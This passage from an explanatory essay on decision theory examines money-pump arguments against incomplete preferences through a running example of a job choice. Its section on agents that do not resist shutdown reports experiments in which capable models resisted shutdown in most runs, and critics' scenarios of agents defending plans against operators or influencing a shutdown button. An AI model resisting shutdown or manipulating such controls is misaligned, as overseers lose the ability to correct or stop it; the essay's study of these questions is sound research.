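The dean's method depends on offers that the professor prefers to accept. Nora has no preference between the research post (A) and the hospital post (B), so a broker cannot count on her to swap them. But her gap persists when either job gets slightly worse, and he can use that. A minus $1,000 scores 9 and 3 on her two weightings, against 6 and 8 for B. B minus $1,000 scores 5 and 7, against 10 and 4 for A.

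For people whose weightings we do not know, Gustafsson gets the same pattern from his definition of a gap and his assumption that if a rational person's gap survives some worsening of one option, it also survives some worsening of the other.

Symmetry can fail in Nora's case. If the research post paid exactly $4,000 more, the jobs would tie on her second weighting and she would still have a gap. The gap would remain if the research post then paid slightly less, but if the hospital post paid even a dollar less, she would prefer the research post. This happens only at the two ends of her $8,000 range, and her original offers are well inside it, so the exception does not protect her.

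Suppose Nora holds A, and a broker offers to swap it for B. He tells her that if she accepts, he will then offer to swap B for A minus $1,000. Gustafsson calls this the Single-Souring Money Pump. Nora has a gap between B and A minus $1,000, so neither choice at the second swap would be irrational. She also has a gap between A and B, so accepting the first swap may seem rational too. If she accepts both, she ends up with the job she started with and $1,000 less.

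But nothing requires Nora to accept both swaps. She could keep A, or take B and keep that. The pump is therefore non-forcing. In a forcing pump, rationality requires the person to go along with the exploiter at every step. A non-forcing pump is a poor scheme for the broker, who may trade B for A and earn nothing. It is also weaker evidence against gaps, because some further rule might exclude certain steps without conflicting with any of Nora's preferences.

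### A rule of precaution

Gustafsson argues that there is such a rule, and that it tells Nora to refuse the first swap. His argument has four premises:

- **The Irrationality of Single Sourings.** Swapping A for B and then B for A minus $1,000 violates some requirement of rationality, because Nora knowingly ends up with a worse version of a job she could have chosen at the start.
- **Rational Decomposition.** If a sequence of choices violates a requirement of rationality, and the person's beliefs and preferences are not themselves irrational, then at least one of the choices is irrational.
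- **Decision-Tree Separability.** Whether a choice is rational depends only on what the person can still reach from that point. When the broker offers the second swap, Nora can no longer keep A. She can only have B or A minus $1,000, and she has a gap between them, so neither choice is irrational. The irrational choice must be the first swap.
- **Future-Choice Independence.** Whether a choice is rational does not depend on what the person actually does later. If the first swap is irrational when Nora goes on to take A minus $1,000, it is also irrational when she keeps B.

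Gustafsson concludes that rationality requires what he calls Minimal Unidimensional Precaution. This principle applies when someone can take X now or move on to a choice between Y and a worse version of X. She must take X if she prefers X to the worse version, does not prefer Y to the worse version, and knows what choices she faces. In the Single-Souring Money Pump, X is A and Y is B, so Nora must keep A.

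The case for Rational Decomposition is that people make choices one at a time. If no choice in a sequence is irrational, and nothing is wrong with the person's beliefs or preferences, then she does nothing irrational at any moment. A rule against the sequence as a whole could not guide her away from it.

Włodek Rabinowicz has proposed a counterexample to Rational Decomposition that fits Nora's two weightings. Her second weighting supports swapping A for B and her first supports swapping B for A minus $1,000, but both count against making the two swaps together. Rabinowicz adds that Nora wrongly expects to keep B, which explains why she would make the first swap even if she looked ahead. Gustafsson replies that if neither swap is irrational, the rule against making both still gives her no guidance at any moment. If the rule makes the second swap irrational, then one of her choices is irrational,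 as Rational Decomposition requires.

Another way to resist the rule is to say that Nora's mistake is the second swap. She might reason that giving up A made sense only if she was going to keep B, so she should now keep B. Gustafsson calls this forward induction, and thinks it gives weight to a sunk cost. Once A is no longer available, he argues, only her preferences between the remaining options should matter. He also thinks that Nora would have reason to regret the first swap but not the second, because she prefers A to what she ended up with but does not prefer B to it.

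Someone could instead hold that the first swap is irrational only if Nora goes on to make the second. Gustafsson took this view in 2016 but now rejects it because it makes the rationality of a choice depend on events that have not happened yet. Under Future-Choice Independence, Nora's predictions about her later choices can still matter, so the principle is compatible with backward induction.

### A pump that forces Nora to pay

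The rule of precaution protects Nora from the Single-Souring Money Pump because she can safely keep A. The Dual-Souring Money Pump, which goes back to Peter Hammond, removes the safe option. Nora first chooses which of two later choices to face. In one, she can have B or A minus $1,000. In the other, she can have A or B minus $1,000. Either way, she may lose $1,000 on a job she could have had without the loss if she had made the other first choice, and the rule does not favor either first choice. But this pump does not force her to lose money either, and the broker might again give her B for A and earn nothing.

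The Precaution Money Pump is different because it uses the rule of precaution against Nora. She starts with A and knows that the broker may make up to four offers. Each point where she must choose is a node. If she accepts an offer, the series ends, and if she refuses, she moves to the next node. The numbers in brackets are scores on her first and second weightings.

| Node | If Nora accepts | If Nora refuses |
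|---|---|---|
| 1 | A minus $1,000 (9, 3) | She goes to node 2 |
| 2 | A minus $2,000 (8, 2) | She goes to node 3 |
| 3 | B (6, 8) | She goes to node 4 |
| 4 | B minus $1,000 (5, 7) | She keeps A (10, 4) |

She reasons backward from the last offer:

- **Node 4.** Nora has a gap between A and B minus $1,000, so neither choice would be irrational.
- **Node 3.** She can take B, or go on and end up with either A or B minus $1,000. B minus $1,000 is a worse version of B, and she does not prefer A to it. Precaution therefore requires her to take B.
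- **Node 2.** Since she would take B at node 3, she is in effect choosing between A minus $2,000 and B. She has a gap between them, so neither choice would be irrational.
- **Node 1.** She can take A minus $1,000, or go on and end up with either A minus $2,000 or B. A minus $2,000 is a worse version of A minus $1,000, and she does not prefer B to it. Precaution therefore requires her to take A minus $1,000.

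Nora could have kept A by refusing all four offers, but she pays $1,000 at the first. The broker gives up nothing and can predict what she will do, so this pump is forcing. She violates Unexploitability by paying, but she would violate precaution by refusing to pay. Gustafsson therefore concludes, by Preferential Invulnerability, that her preferences are irrational.

This reasoning might seem to assume that Nora would trust herself even after an irrational refusal. Gustafsson avoids the assumption by ruling out each possible number of refusals in turn:

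1. Suppose Nora could refuse three times without being irrational. She would then still trust her own rationality at node 4, and the reasoning above would make it irrational to refuse B at node 3. This contradicts the supposition.
2. Suppose she could refuse only twice without being irrational. Refusing at node 3 would then be irrational, so she would take B there. But in that case precaution would have required her to pay at node 1, which is another contradiction.
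3. Suppose she could refuse only once. Refusing at node 2 would then be irrational, so she would take A minus $2,000. But she could have had A minus $1,000 at node 1, so the first refusal was irrational after all.

Complete preferences would have protected Nora. If she had settled on her first weighting, she would choose A at node 4 and refuse every offer. If she had settled on her second weighting, she would refuse the first two offers and take B at node 3. If she were indifferent between A and B, she would choose A at node 4, because B minus $1,000 would be worse than either job at its original salary. Knowing this, she would have no reason to pay at node 1.

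One might reply that Nora could adopt one of these rankings when the broker appears. Gustafsson answers that if she has to give up her incomplete preferences to avoid exploitation, the argument has succeeded against them.

The broker can also ask for more than $1,000, such as $3,000 at node 1 and $3,500 at node 2. A minus $3,500 scores 6.5 and 0.5, and Nora still does not prefer B to it, so the same reasoning leads her to pay $3,000. Gustafsson also sketches a ruinous version, in which someone pays a large sum at the start to avoid a long series of such pumps. This version works only if her gaps persist under small changes in money. His argument does not need a large loss, because he holds that paying anything for what you could have kept for free is irrational.

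Gustafsson treats a preference as a disposition to rank two options in a certain way if one were to compare them. On this account, even if the argument succeeds, it does not require Nora to form an opinion about every possible pair of options, which nobody could do. Similarly, a calculator can work out a sum without having the answer stored. Nora already has a procedure for comparing jobs, but it sometimes gives no ranking. To satisfy completeness, she would need a way to settle disagreements between her two weightings, such as a fixed share of weight for each.

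### The weakest premises

Someone who thinks gaps are rational has to reject at least one of these premises. *There are no coherence theorems* argues that money-pump arguments, unlike theorems, need substantive assumptions that may be false. It also distinguishes two conclusions people draw from these arguments. One is the claim that rationality requires agents to satisfy a condition such as completeness. The other is the prediction, common in AI safety, that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will satisfy it. If Preferential Invulnerability is true, the chance of meeting an exploiter is irrelevant to the claim about rationality, but it could matter a great deal to the prediction about artificial agents.

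The rule of precaution is hard to accept when Nora knows what she will do later. Suppose she always settles choices between options she cannot rank by the view from the office, and the hospital (B) has the better view. In the Single-Souring Money Pump, she is certain that she will keep B if she swaps A for it. The rule still forbids the swap, although the loss it guards against will not happen. It seems more natural to say that she can take B and then refuse the second swap.

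Gustafsson replies that his argument for precaution makes no assumptions about what Nora believes, so its premises are just as plausible when she is certain. He suspects that the objection seems strong because people think it would be irrational for her to depart from her usual way of settling such choices, a view that contradicts Decision-Tree Separability. But someone can find the result implausible without thinking this, because Nora may be free to make the second swap and still know that she won't. If precaution is wrong in that case, at least one of the premises behind it is false.

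Gustafsson also defends precaution more directly. He argues that swapping A for B could leave Nora with A minus $1,000 and has no possible upside, because she does not prefer B to A. But she can lack that preference and still have something to gain. On her second weighting, the swap gains 4 points if she keeps B and loses 1 point if she goes on to take A minus $1,000. On the same weighting, refusing to pay at node 1 of the Precaution Money Pump gains 5 points if she ends up with B and loses 1 point if she ends up with A minus $2,000. Someone who was indifferent between the two jobs would have no such gain. Without precaution, Nora could refuse to pay at node 1, and the pump would not be forcing.

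The Irrationality of Single Sourings also goes further than Unexploitability, which applies only when someone pays for what she could have kept by walking away. Gustafsson limits Unexploitability in this way because, in some cases with an infinite series of offers, even people with clearly rational preferences take a worse version of something they could have had, so doing this is not always irrational. The Irrationality of Single Sourings lacks this limit, and the Precaution Money Pump depends on that. At node 3, precaution keeps Nora from ending up with B minus $1,000 when she could have had B, but walking away would have left her with A, not B. At node 1, it keeps her from ending up with A minus $2,000 by making her accept A minus $1,000, and Unexploitability forbids both outcomes. The infinite cases do not refute the Irrationality of Single Sourings, which covers only two successive choices.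 But someone can agree that it is irrational to pay for what you already have without accepting this broader principle.

Decision-Tree Separability is the most important premise to examine, because it rules out the simplest way for Nora to protect herself. If she may take into account that she gave up A, she can swap A for B and then refuse to take A back at a lower salary. Refusing would not violate her preferences, since she has a gap between B and A minus $1,000. The irrational choice would then be the second swap, and Gustafsson would have no argument that she must refuse the first.

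## Replies to the money pump: letting past choices count

Nora can protect herself from both pumps by remembering which options she has turned down. In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option you like less than one you have already turned down. Nora can follow it without forming a preference between the research post (A) and the hospital post (B). But the policy makes her past choices relevant to what she may do now, which Gustafsson's Decision-Tree Separability rules out.

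### The two pumps again

In the Single-Souring Money Pump, Nora can keep A under Thornley's policy, or swap it for B and then refuse A minus $1,000. Either way, she ends up with one of the original jobs at its original salary.

In the Precaution Money Pump, the policy settles what she does at two of the four nodes:

| Node | Offer | What Nora has already turned down | What the policy allows |
|---|---|---|---|
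| 1 | A minus $1,000 | Nothing | Accept or refuse |
| 2 | A minus $2,000 | A minus $1,000 | Refuse |
| 3 | B | A minus $1,000 and A minus $2,000 | Accept or refuse |
| 4 | B minus $1,000 | The same two offers, and B | Refuse and keep A |

Precaution required Nora to take B at node 3 because continuing might have left her with B minus $1,000. Now she knows she would refuse that offer, so at node 3 she is choosing between B and A.

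At node 1 Nora has not turned anything down, so the policy does not yet apply. But she can work out that refusing to pay will leave her with A or B. She prefers A to A minus $1,000, and she has a gap between B and A minus $1,000, so refusing could turn out better than paying and could not turn out worse. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* defends a general principle, precautionary backward induction, which forbids an option that might turn out worse than the alternative and could not turn out better. If Nora follows Thornley's policy, this principle requires her to refuse to pay, which keeps her out of the pump.

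The conflict with Decision-Tree Separability is easiest to see at node 4. Nora has a gap between A and B minus $1,000, and someone with the same preferences who faced only that choice could take either. Nora may not take B minus $1,000, only because she refused B one step earlier. Separability implies that her refusal cannot matter, because B is no longer available. If it does matter, Gustafsson's derivation of precaution fails.

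Nora could also follow the policy as a mere habit, without denying separability. But that would not answer Gustafsson, who holds that precaution applies however sure she is of what she will do later. To block his argument, a defender has to say that taking B minus $1,000 at node 4 would be irrational.

Thornley proves that the policy never makes a person act against her preferences if her strict preferences are transitive, she knows in advance what offers she will get, and she reasons backward from the last one. Suppose she turned down A and must now choose between X and Y. The policy could make her act against her preferences only if she preferred X to Y but it forbade X because she preferred A to X. By transitivity, she would then prefer A to Y as well. She would have foreseen that both remaining options were worse than A, so she would have kept A.

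The policy can leave an agent worse off when offers come as a surprise. Suppose Nora turns down A for B, and then the hospital unexpectedly closes. If the research institute now offers her A minus $1,000, the policy as Thornley words it requires her to refuse and stay unemployed.

### A rule that cannot lead to a sure loss

Sami Petersen avoids this problem in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) by letting the past decide only among plans that Nora's present preferences leave open. The rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, has two steps. At each node:

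1. Nora considers the plans she can still carry out and removes any plan that she likes less than another. She also removes any plan that she ranks exactly level with one she has removed.
2. Among the plans that are left, she removes any that was less choiceworthy than another of them at an earlier node.

She may then follow any plan that remains. At the start of the Single-Souring Money Pump, the first step removes the plan that ends with A minus $1,000, because she prefers A. If she swaps A for B, the first step no longer removes that plan, because A is gone and she has a gap between B and A minus $1,000. The second step removes it instead, because it was ruled out at the start and the plan of keeping B was not. If the hospital closes, she may accept A minus $1,000, because the only alternative is unemployment, which she likes less.

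Petersen calls a person unexploitable if her preferences never force her to accept a sure loss. She is opportunistic if, in addition, she never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain when her preferences merely allow it. Someone with both properties is invulnerable.

The main theorem covers a person who knows the whole series of choices and whose preferences are Suzumura consistent. Nora's preferences meet this condition because they are transitive. At any later node, the rule permits a plan she can still carry out if and only if it permitted that plan at the start. So she never ends up with an outcome she had reason to reject at the start, and she never has to abandon a plan that was acceptable when she adopted it. She can reach exactly the outcomes that survive the first step at the start.

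The result also holds when the series includes chance events, under three further conditions. She must judge a plan by what it would have her do in every contingency, her ranking of the rest of a plan must not change as she carries it out, and the chance of an event must not depend on what she plans to do afterwards. Petersen can drop the last condition if the agent applies the rule by backward induction. Backward induction with the first step alone can still lead to an outcome worse than another she could have had.

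Petersen also proves that even a shortsighted person with consistent preferences is safe from forcing money pumps when there is no uncertainty. This is compatible with Gustafsson's description of the Precaution Money Pump as forcing, because Petersen calls a pump forcing only if the person's preferences compel every step. Nora's preferences allow her to refuse all four offers, but the rule of precaution makes her pay. The theorem therefore establishes that a person with gaps can avoid every sure loss without choosing against her preferences, but not that rationality lets past options count, which Gustafsson denies.

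### Resolute choice

Gustafsson defends separability by attacking resolute choice, which means sticking to a plan because one has adopted it, even if one would otherwise have chosen differently. *Money-Pump Arguments* distinguishes six versions of resolute choice.

In the boldest version, a person follows her plan even when she now prefers to depart from it. People with cyclic preferences need a version this strong. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* describes a person who knows someone is trying to pump her and refuses a trade she would prefer in isolation, because nothing obliges her to be shortsighted. Gustafsson replies that her preferences should already include everything she cares about, so acting against them is irrational. Nora doesn't need this version, because she never has to refuse something she prefers.

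In another version, a person changes her preferences when she adopts a plan, so Nora would start to prefer B to A minus $1,000 as soon as she gave up A. Gustafsson thinks this concedes the argument, just as adopting a complete ranking when the broker appears would. A person might instead become unable to depart from her plan. But Nora can still say yes to the broker, and a way to bind herself would be an extra option that the original series of offers did not include. An exploiter could also make changing her preferences or binding herself so expensive that she would not do it.

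Two more versions appeal to a preference for being steadfast. In the first, this is a preference about Nora's other preferences, and Gustafsson says it belongs in her overall ranking with everything else she cares about. In the second, it is already in that ranking, so "A minus $1,000 after giving up A" counts as a different outcome from A minus $1,000 on its own, and Nora may like the former less. Gustafsson considers it irrational to care about this difference for its own sake, because A is a sunk cost once it is gone.

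Thornley's policy belongs to the last version, which Gustafsson calls the Conservative Approach. It says to follow your plan unless you prefer to depart from it. Gustafsson admits that his objection to acting against one's preferences does not apply here. He argues instead that nothing would be wrong with departing. Suppose Nora planned to refuse every offer and has reached node 4. When she made her plan, she did not prefer ending up with A to B minus $1,000. She presumably rejected the plan that ends with B minus $1,000 only because another plan ended with B. B is no longer available, so that reason no longer applies. Taking B minus $1,000 would make her earlier refusal of B look foolish, but the fault would be in that refusal.

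In replies on the Effective Altruism Forum, Gustafsson makes the same objection to a policy like Thornley's. He adds that even if Nora remembers the research post perfectly well, the memory gives her no reason to refuse A minus $1,000 when the only alternative is B.

One answer is that Nora does not commit the usual sunk-cost mistake. Someone who sits through a bad film because she paid for the ticket, when she would rather go home, acts against her preferences. Nora has no preference between her options, so she doesn't act against one by letting her past choice count. But Gustafsson can accept this, because he claims only that she isn't required to keep B.

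A stronger answer is that Thornley's policy seems to place Nora's mistake closer to where we would ordinarily criticize her. Everyone in this debate agrees that something has gone wrong if she gives up A and knowingly ends up with A minus $1,000. According to Gustafsson, the mistake is taking B in the first place, so she acts irrationally even if she then keeps B and is content with it. Under Thornley's policy, the mistake is buying back job A on worse terms. However, if we accept this policy, we have to accept that two people with the same preferences and the same options can differ in what they may rationally choose.

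Petersen's theorem helps explain why the past might matter. Without the second step of the rule, Nora would permit herself at node 4 to complete a plan she ruled out at node 1, although she has learned nothing new and her preferences haven't changed. Gustafsson can respond that her options have changed, and that the option she lost was the only reason to rule the plan out. Whether this answers the worry depends on whether rationality applies to a person's conduct over time or only to each choice as she makes it.

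Włodek Rabinowicz, who proposed the counterexample to Rational Decomposition, draws a more limited lesson from arguments of this kind. In *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch-Book Arguments* (2006), he holds that arguments from practical losses support only a conditional conclusion, that people should meet the constraints if they want to be able to make disunified decisions without incurring such losses. The arguments do not establish that the constraints are rational in themselves. Isaac Levi goes further and denies that arguments based on choices over time have any force. On Rabinowicz's view, Nora would need complete preferences if she treated each offer as a fresh problem, but the argument would give her no reason to complete her preferences if she could carry out a plan.

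Gustafsson also points out that a wish to avoid money pumps cannot be the only reason for adopting the policy, because complete preferences would avoid them too. That is correct, but for the same reason, Nora's possible loss does not favor complete preferences over the policy unless something else rules the policy out. Gustafsson acknowledges this by dividing his case into the pump and the defence of separability. His case therefore depends mainly on the second part, which concerns whether lost options are relevant, not what Nora loses by having gaps in her preferences.

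A designer could build an artificial agent that follows Thornley's policy, and it would be just as safe from these pumps as an agent with complete preferences. This is a further problem for the prediction that advanced artificial agents will have complete preferences. Gustafsson sees no reason why separability would be less plausible for artificial agents than for people, but such an agent could be built even if he is right about what rationality requires.

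### How much caution is reasonable

Precaution is also open to doubt when Nora is uncertain what she will do later. At node 3, it requires her to take B however unlikely she is to accept B minus $1,000 at node 4. If the chance is 1% and she would otherwise keep A, going on scores an average of 9.95 on her first weighting and 4.03 on her second, against 6 and 8 for B, so she still has a gap between going on and taking B.

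Precaution would be right for someone who was indifferent between A and B, because even a 1% chance of a worse outcome should decide between options they value equally. But Nora cannot rank her options, so a small risk should not settle her choice, just as a small raise does not. The principle may seem compelling because we mistake a gap in preferences for indifference.

The advice to pay at node 1 is even stranger, because A minus $1,000 scores 9 and 3 while A scores 10 and 4. Both of Nora's weightings therefore favor keeping A, which she could have done for free. Gustafsson takes the payment as evidence against her preferences, but it could equally be evidence against the principle behind the advice. He derives that principle, precaution, from other premises, so rejecting it means rejecting one of them, which strengthens the case for rejecting separability.

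### Has Nora completed her preferences after all?

If Nora always keeps B over A minus $1,000 after giving up A, she behaves like someone who prefers B. An observer who saw only those choices could describe her with a complete ranking. Perhaps, then, the policy protects her only by making her act as if her preferences were complete, in which case defenders of completeness are right in practice.

What a person does on one path does not determine her preferences. Petersen and Eric Chen distinguish between what a person's preferences permit, what those preferences require, and what she actually chooses. They describe a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule sets off toward the hay, we can predict that it will get there. That doesn't mean it prefers hay, because it could just as well have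 set off toward the water.

We can test the difference by looking at further choices. Suppose someone offers Nora A, B and A⁺, the research post with $1,000 more, and she takes B. A complete ranking on which she prefers B to A⁺ would explain this, but she might take A⁺ if offered the same three jobs again. A ranking on which she is indifferent between B and A⁺ would also explain it, but then she would have to prefer the hospital post to A⁺ if the hospital raised its salary by $1,000. She doesn't, since the two jobs score 7 and 9 against 11 and 5. Each ranking fits her first choice but wrongly predicts another. We can always find some complete ranking that fits a finite record of choices afterwards, but we would learn little from it about what she would have done with different offers.

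A more ambitious version of the objection holds that a capable agent with gaps in its preferences would choose to fill them. John Wentworth once described an agent that prefers anchovy pizza when it has anchovy and mushroom pizza when it has mushroom. It never trades one for the other, and Wentworth thought it need not lose anything as a result. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), by Wentworth and David Lorell, retracts this and holds that incomplete preferences do lead to dominated strategies, which are worse by the agent's own preferences than another strategy it could have followed.

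Such an agent can be pictured as a committee of "subagents". Each member has complete preferences, and the committee makes a change only if no member objects. Nora's two weightings can serve as the subagents. Suppose she has taken the hospital post, and the hospital offers her two contract changes, one after the other. More laboratory time would add 5 points on her first weighting and subtract 1 on her second. More time with patients would subtract 1 point on her first weighting and add 5 on her second.

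| What Nora accepts | First weighting | Second weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 6 | 8 |
| Laboratory time only | 11 | 7 |
| Patient time only | 5 | 13 |
| Both changes | 10 | 12 |

If each weighting can veto a change, Nora refuses both changes, although accepting both would have been better on each weighting. The committee members would do better to strike a bargain, but Wentworth worries that an agent that kept making such bargains would end up acting as if it had complete preferences. He expects that a single agent with the same gaps would commit itself in advance to the same behaviour, but says he has not worked through the mathematics.

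The example shows that simply refusing to trade is a poor policy, but Petersen's rule already deals with it because Nora compares whole plans. She rules out refusing both changes and may follow any of the other three plans. She does not have to settle how many points on one weighting are worth a point on the other, as complete preferences would require. Petersen therefore argues that the agent has nothing to gain from the bargain, since the theorem guarantees that the agent could not foresee any other course of action being better by its own preferences.

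### When choices narrow over time

Even if Nora never decides to fill her gap, her past choices might gradually close it. As she makes more choices, fewer options might remain permissible, until she acts as if her preferences were complete. Petersen calls this worry trammelling. Petersen and Chen argue that it does not happen when she knows what choices are coming, because she picks a plan at the start and the rule later forbids only what she had already ruled out. Their argument is conceptual, not a formal proof.

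Surprise offers are different. Suppose Nora turns down A for B and believes the matter is closed. A week later, the research institute offers her A minus $1,000. She never compared all three jobs at once, and before last week she could have chosen either B or A minus $1,000. But an extended version of the rule, which also counts options from before the surprise, requires her to keep B.

Nora originally could not rank B against the research post at any salary from $4,000 below its current level to $4,000 above. After she turns down A, she will refuse the research post at any lower salary, which removes half of that range. If the institute then offers $3,000 more and she turns that down too, only salaries $3,000 to $4,000 above the current level remain in the range. From then on, she acts almost as if the research post were worth $4,000 less to her than the hospital post, which is the difference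 her second weighting implies.

However, the narrowing depends on which choices she makes. If, after turning down A, she had accepted the research post with $2,000 more, she would have given up B. She could then still accept or decline any hospital offer between B's original salary and $6,000 above it.

Petersen proves some limits on trammelling. If a surprise gives Nora new ways to reach the same outcomes but no new outcomes, she loses no freedom. With transitive preferences and no chance events, she also stays free to choose among options she cannot compare, as long as she prefers no other option to any of them. If the options fall into separate classes, so that she can compare any two options in the same class but no two from different classes, at least one option from each class always remains open to her.

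Nora's jobs do not fall into such classes. She can compare the research post plus $5,000 with both A and B, although she cannot compare A with B. The last guarantee therefore does not apply to her, and a long run of surprise offers could leave her very little freedom in practice.

Still, Nora's past choices can narrow what she will do without giving her a new preference. She refuses A minus $1,000 because she could have had A, and she might have accepted A minus $1,000 if she had never been offered A. Someone who had come to prefer B would refuse it whether or not they had been offered A. An observer who knows only which offers Nora received and how she responded cannot tell whether she has come to prefer B.

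### Agents that do not resist shutdown

This dispute matters to AI researchers because some proposals for agents that do not resist shutdown rely on preferential gaps. The aim is an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thorstad (2026) explains in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that Thornley proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent will try to prevent the press if it prefers the outcome where the button stays unpressed, and will press the button itself if it prefers the reverse. Thornley therefore proposes agents that have no preference between a shorter and a longer run. Indifference would not be enough, because any small advantage on one side would create a preference. The proposal would fail if capable agents had to replace these gaps with preferences to avoid losses.

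Wentworth doubts that Petersen's results help here. The agent might pick a plan in which the button stays unpressed and then defend that plan against its operators, exactly as if it had preferred it all along, even though another plan was permissible at the start. Another critic describes an agent that can take A now or go on to choose between B and A⁺. Petersen's rule forbids A, because A⁺ is better. If the button is unpressed in A and A⁺ but pressed in B, the agent may take steps that affect the button in order to get A⁺.

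Petersen agrees that having several permissible plans does not make an agent safe to shut down. The plans are meant to leave the agent with no reason to make running for one length of time more likely than running for another, and Thornley adds further conditions on how the agent acts. Petersen had not yet worked out how the rule combines with those conditions, so the theorem does not show whether such an agent would interfere with the shutdown button.

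By 2026, researchers had trained simple agents of this kind. Thorstad describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, on agents that collect coins in small grid worlds. The training rewards agents for choosing at random between run lengths and for collecting as many coins as possible in a run of any given length. The agents came close to the best possible scores on both measures.

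Thorstad objects that this imposes a high "safety tax", a loss of performance in exchange for safety. In one example, a run lasts two steps, but the agent can extend it to five by moving onto a button. An ordinary agent often learns to extend the run and collect more coins. The new kind of agent chooses at random between the two lengths, however many coins the longer run would bring. The people who wanted the coins lose out, but this is not a money pump, because the agent loses nothing according to its own preferences.

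Whether the tax is justified depends on how hard it is to get agents to accept shutdown by other means, and Thorstad thinks existing arguments leave this open. Thornley's theorem assumes that the agent does not care about interfering with the shutdown button as such. But a request to shut down is evidence that continuing may be harmful, and an agent that cares about people's wishes may want to comply. Thorstad also reviews an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which the three most capable of thirteen models resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Thorstad takes this as some evidence that models resist shutdown, but not strong evidence that they would do so when continuing would be catastrophic.

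*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* proposes a different solution to the shutdown problem. In its proposal, obeying an instruction to shut down takes absolute priority over the agent's other tasks, so no amount of success at those tasks could outweigh it. The agent then shuts down because it prefers to obey the instruction, and does not need a preferential gap between longer and shorter runs.

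## Arguments from risk that need no exploiter

Nora can escape the money pumps by considering which jobs she has already turned down. This strategy does not help when she makes a single choice between gambles, because there are no earlier choices to consider. In some of these single choices, plausible rules about risk conflict if she has a preferential gap, even though nobody is trying to exploit her.

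### Two sealed envelopes

Someone tosses a fair coin, hides the result and offers Nora two sealed envelopes. The coin determines which job contract each envelope contains. The numbers in brackets are scores on her first and second weightings.

| Envelope | Heads | Tails | Average scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A (10, 4) | B (6, 8) | 8 and 6 |
| Second | B plus $1,000 (7, 9) | A plus $1,000 (11, 5) | 9 and 7 |

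The second envelope has the higher average on both weightings, which suggests that Nora should prefer it. But she cannot rank A against B plus $1,000, or B against A plus $1,000, so however the coin landed, she would have no preference between the two contracts if she could read them.

*Take the sugar* (Hare 2010) introduced this puzzle, which philosophers call opaque sweetening. Nora knows that the second envelope contains an extra $1,000, but not which job comes with it. According to *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance*, Hare developed two rules for such cases and cautiously favored prospectism, under which she must choose the option with the best prospects (the chances of each possible outcome), and so must take the second envelope. The other rule, deferentialism, lets her use a different weighting for each result of the coin. If she uses the first weighting for heads and the second for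 tails, the first envelope averages 9 and the second 6, so she may take the first.

### The case for taking the money

In his simplest argument, Hare adds a third envelope, which contains A plus $1,000 on heads and B plus $1,000 on tails. Nora should prefer it to the first envelope, because it gives her the same job with more money on either result. The third also offers the same chances of the same contracts as the second, so if she does not care which side of the coin goes with which job, she should prefer the second to the first as well.

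Stochastic Dominance gives the same answer. It requires Nora to prefer one gamble to another if, for every possible outcome, the first is at least as likely as the second to give her something she ranks at least as high, and for some outcome it is more likely to. *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) argues for using the principle even when some outcomes are not comparable.

Someone who thinks the money is optional may doubt that Nora can ignore the side of the coin when she cannot compare the jobs. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, answer this doubt by starting from outcomes she can compare. Suppose unemployment (U) is worse than either job in every respect she cares about. She should not mind whether she gets A on heads and U on tails or the reverse, and the same goes for B and U. Now consider four gambles with three equally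 likely results:

| Gamble | Result 1 | Result 2 | Result 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | A | B | U |
| G2 | U | B | A |
| G3 | B | U | A |
| G4 | B | A | U |

Each gamble is the one above it with U and one of the jobs swapped. By the Sure-Thing Principle, Nora can ignore any result on which two gambles give her the same thing, so she should be indifferent at each step. By transitivity, she should be indifferent between G1 and G4, which differ only in that A and B are swapped. So she should not care which job comes with which side of the coin.

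A critic could reject the starting point and say that the side of the coin matters even when one outcome is better in every respect. Francis and Gustafsson reply that we would then have to abandon almost all reasoning based on probabilities.

### The case that the money is optional

The opposing principle, which Hare calls Recognition, allows Nora to take either envelope if, however the coin lands, she would not prefer either envelope's contents to the other's. One argument for it is that she is certain she would not prefer the second envelope if she saw how the coin landed, so it seems odd to require her to prefer it now.

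Francis and Gustafsson point out that people should not always adopt an attitude just because they would have it with full information. Suppose a coin is tossed, and one envelope contains A plus $1,000 if it lands heads and A if it lands tails, while another contains the reverse. Nora would prefer one of the envelopes if she saw how the coin landed, but she should be indifferent until then. The argument therefore needs a reason why she may adopt the lack of preference she would have with full information.

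Miriam Schoenfield defends Recognition differently, arguing that it would be a mistake to require choices that we are certain will bring no improvement in value. Francis and Gustafsson think that this way of judging gambles would also support a stronger rule, that Nora should prefer a gamble if it gives her something she prefers on some result and never gives her something she likes less. The stronger rule leads to a cycle:

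| Gamble | Result 1 | Result 2 | Result 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | A plus $1,000 | B | A |
| H2 | A | A plus $1,000 | B |
| H3 | B | A | A plus $1,000 |

H1 beats H2 on the first result, H2 beats H3 on the second, and H3 beats H1 on the third. In each comparison, Nora has a gap on the remaining results, so the rule requires her to prefer H1 to H2, H2 to H3, and H3 to H1, even though all three gambles offer the same chances of the same jobs.

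Someone could accept Recognition without the stronger rule. But Francis and Gustafsson suggest that comparing the reasons for each outcome separately shows what Nora gains from the second envelope, even though she would not prefer its contents on either result. The advantages of research count for one envelope on heads and for the other on tails, so they cancel out, and so do the advantages of hospital work. This leaves the extra $1,000 as a reason to choose the second envelope.

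Nora can take the money and still have no preference between the jobs. Opaque sweetening is therefore a problem for people who accept both gaps and Recognition, but not for everyone who accepts gaps.

### Negative Dominance

In a harder case, Nora gets a third offer, a teaching post (C) that scores 7 on one weighting and 5 on the other. She cannot rank C against A, which scores 10 and 4, or against B, which scores 6 and 8. Suppose she can either take C or toss a fair coin to decide between A and B. The toss averages 8 and 6, which is higher than C on both weightings. If she ranks gambles by their averages, she prefers the toss to C, even though she prefers neither A nor B to C.

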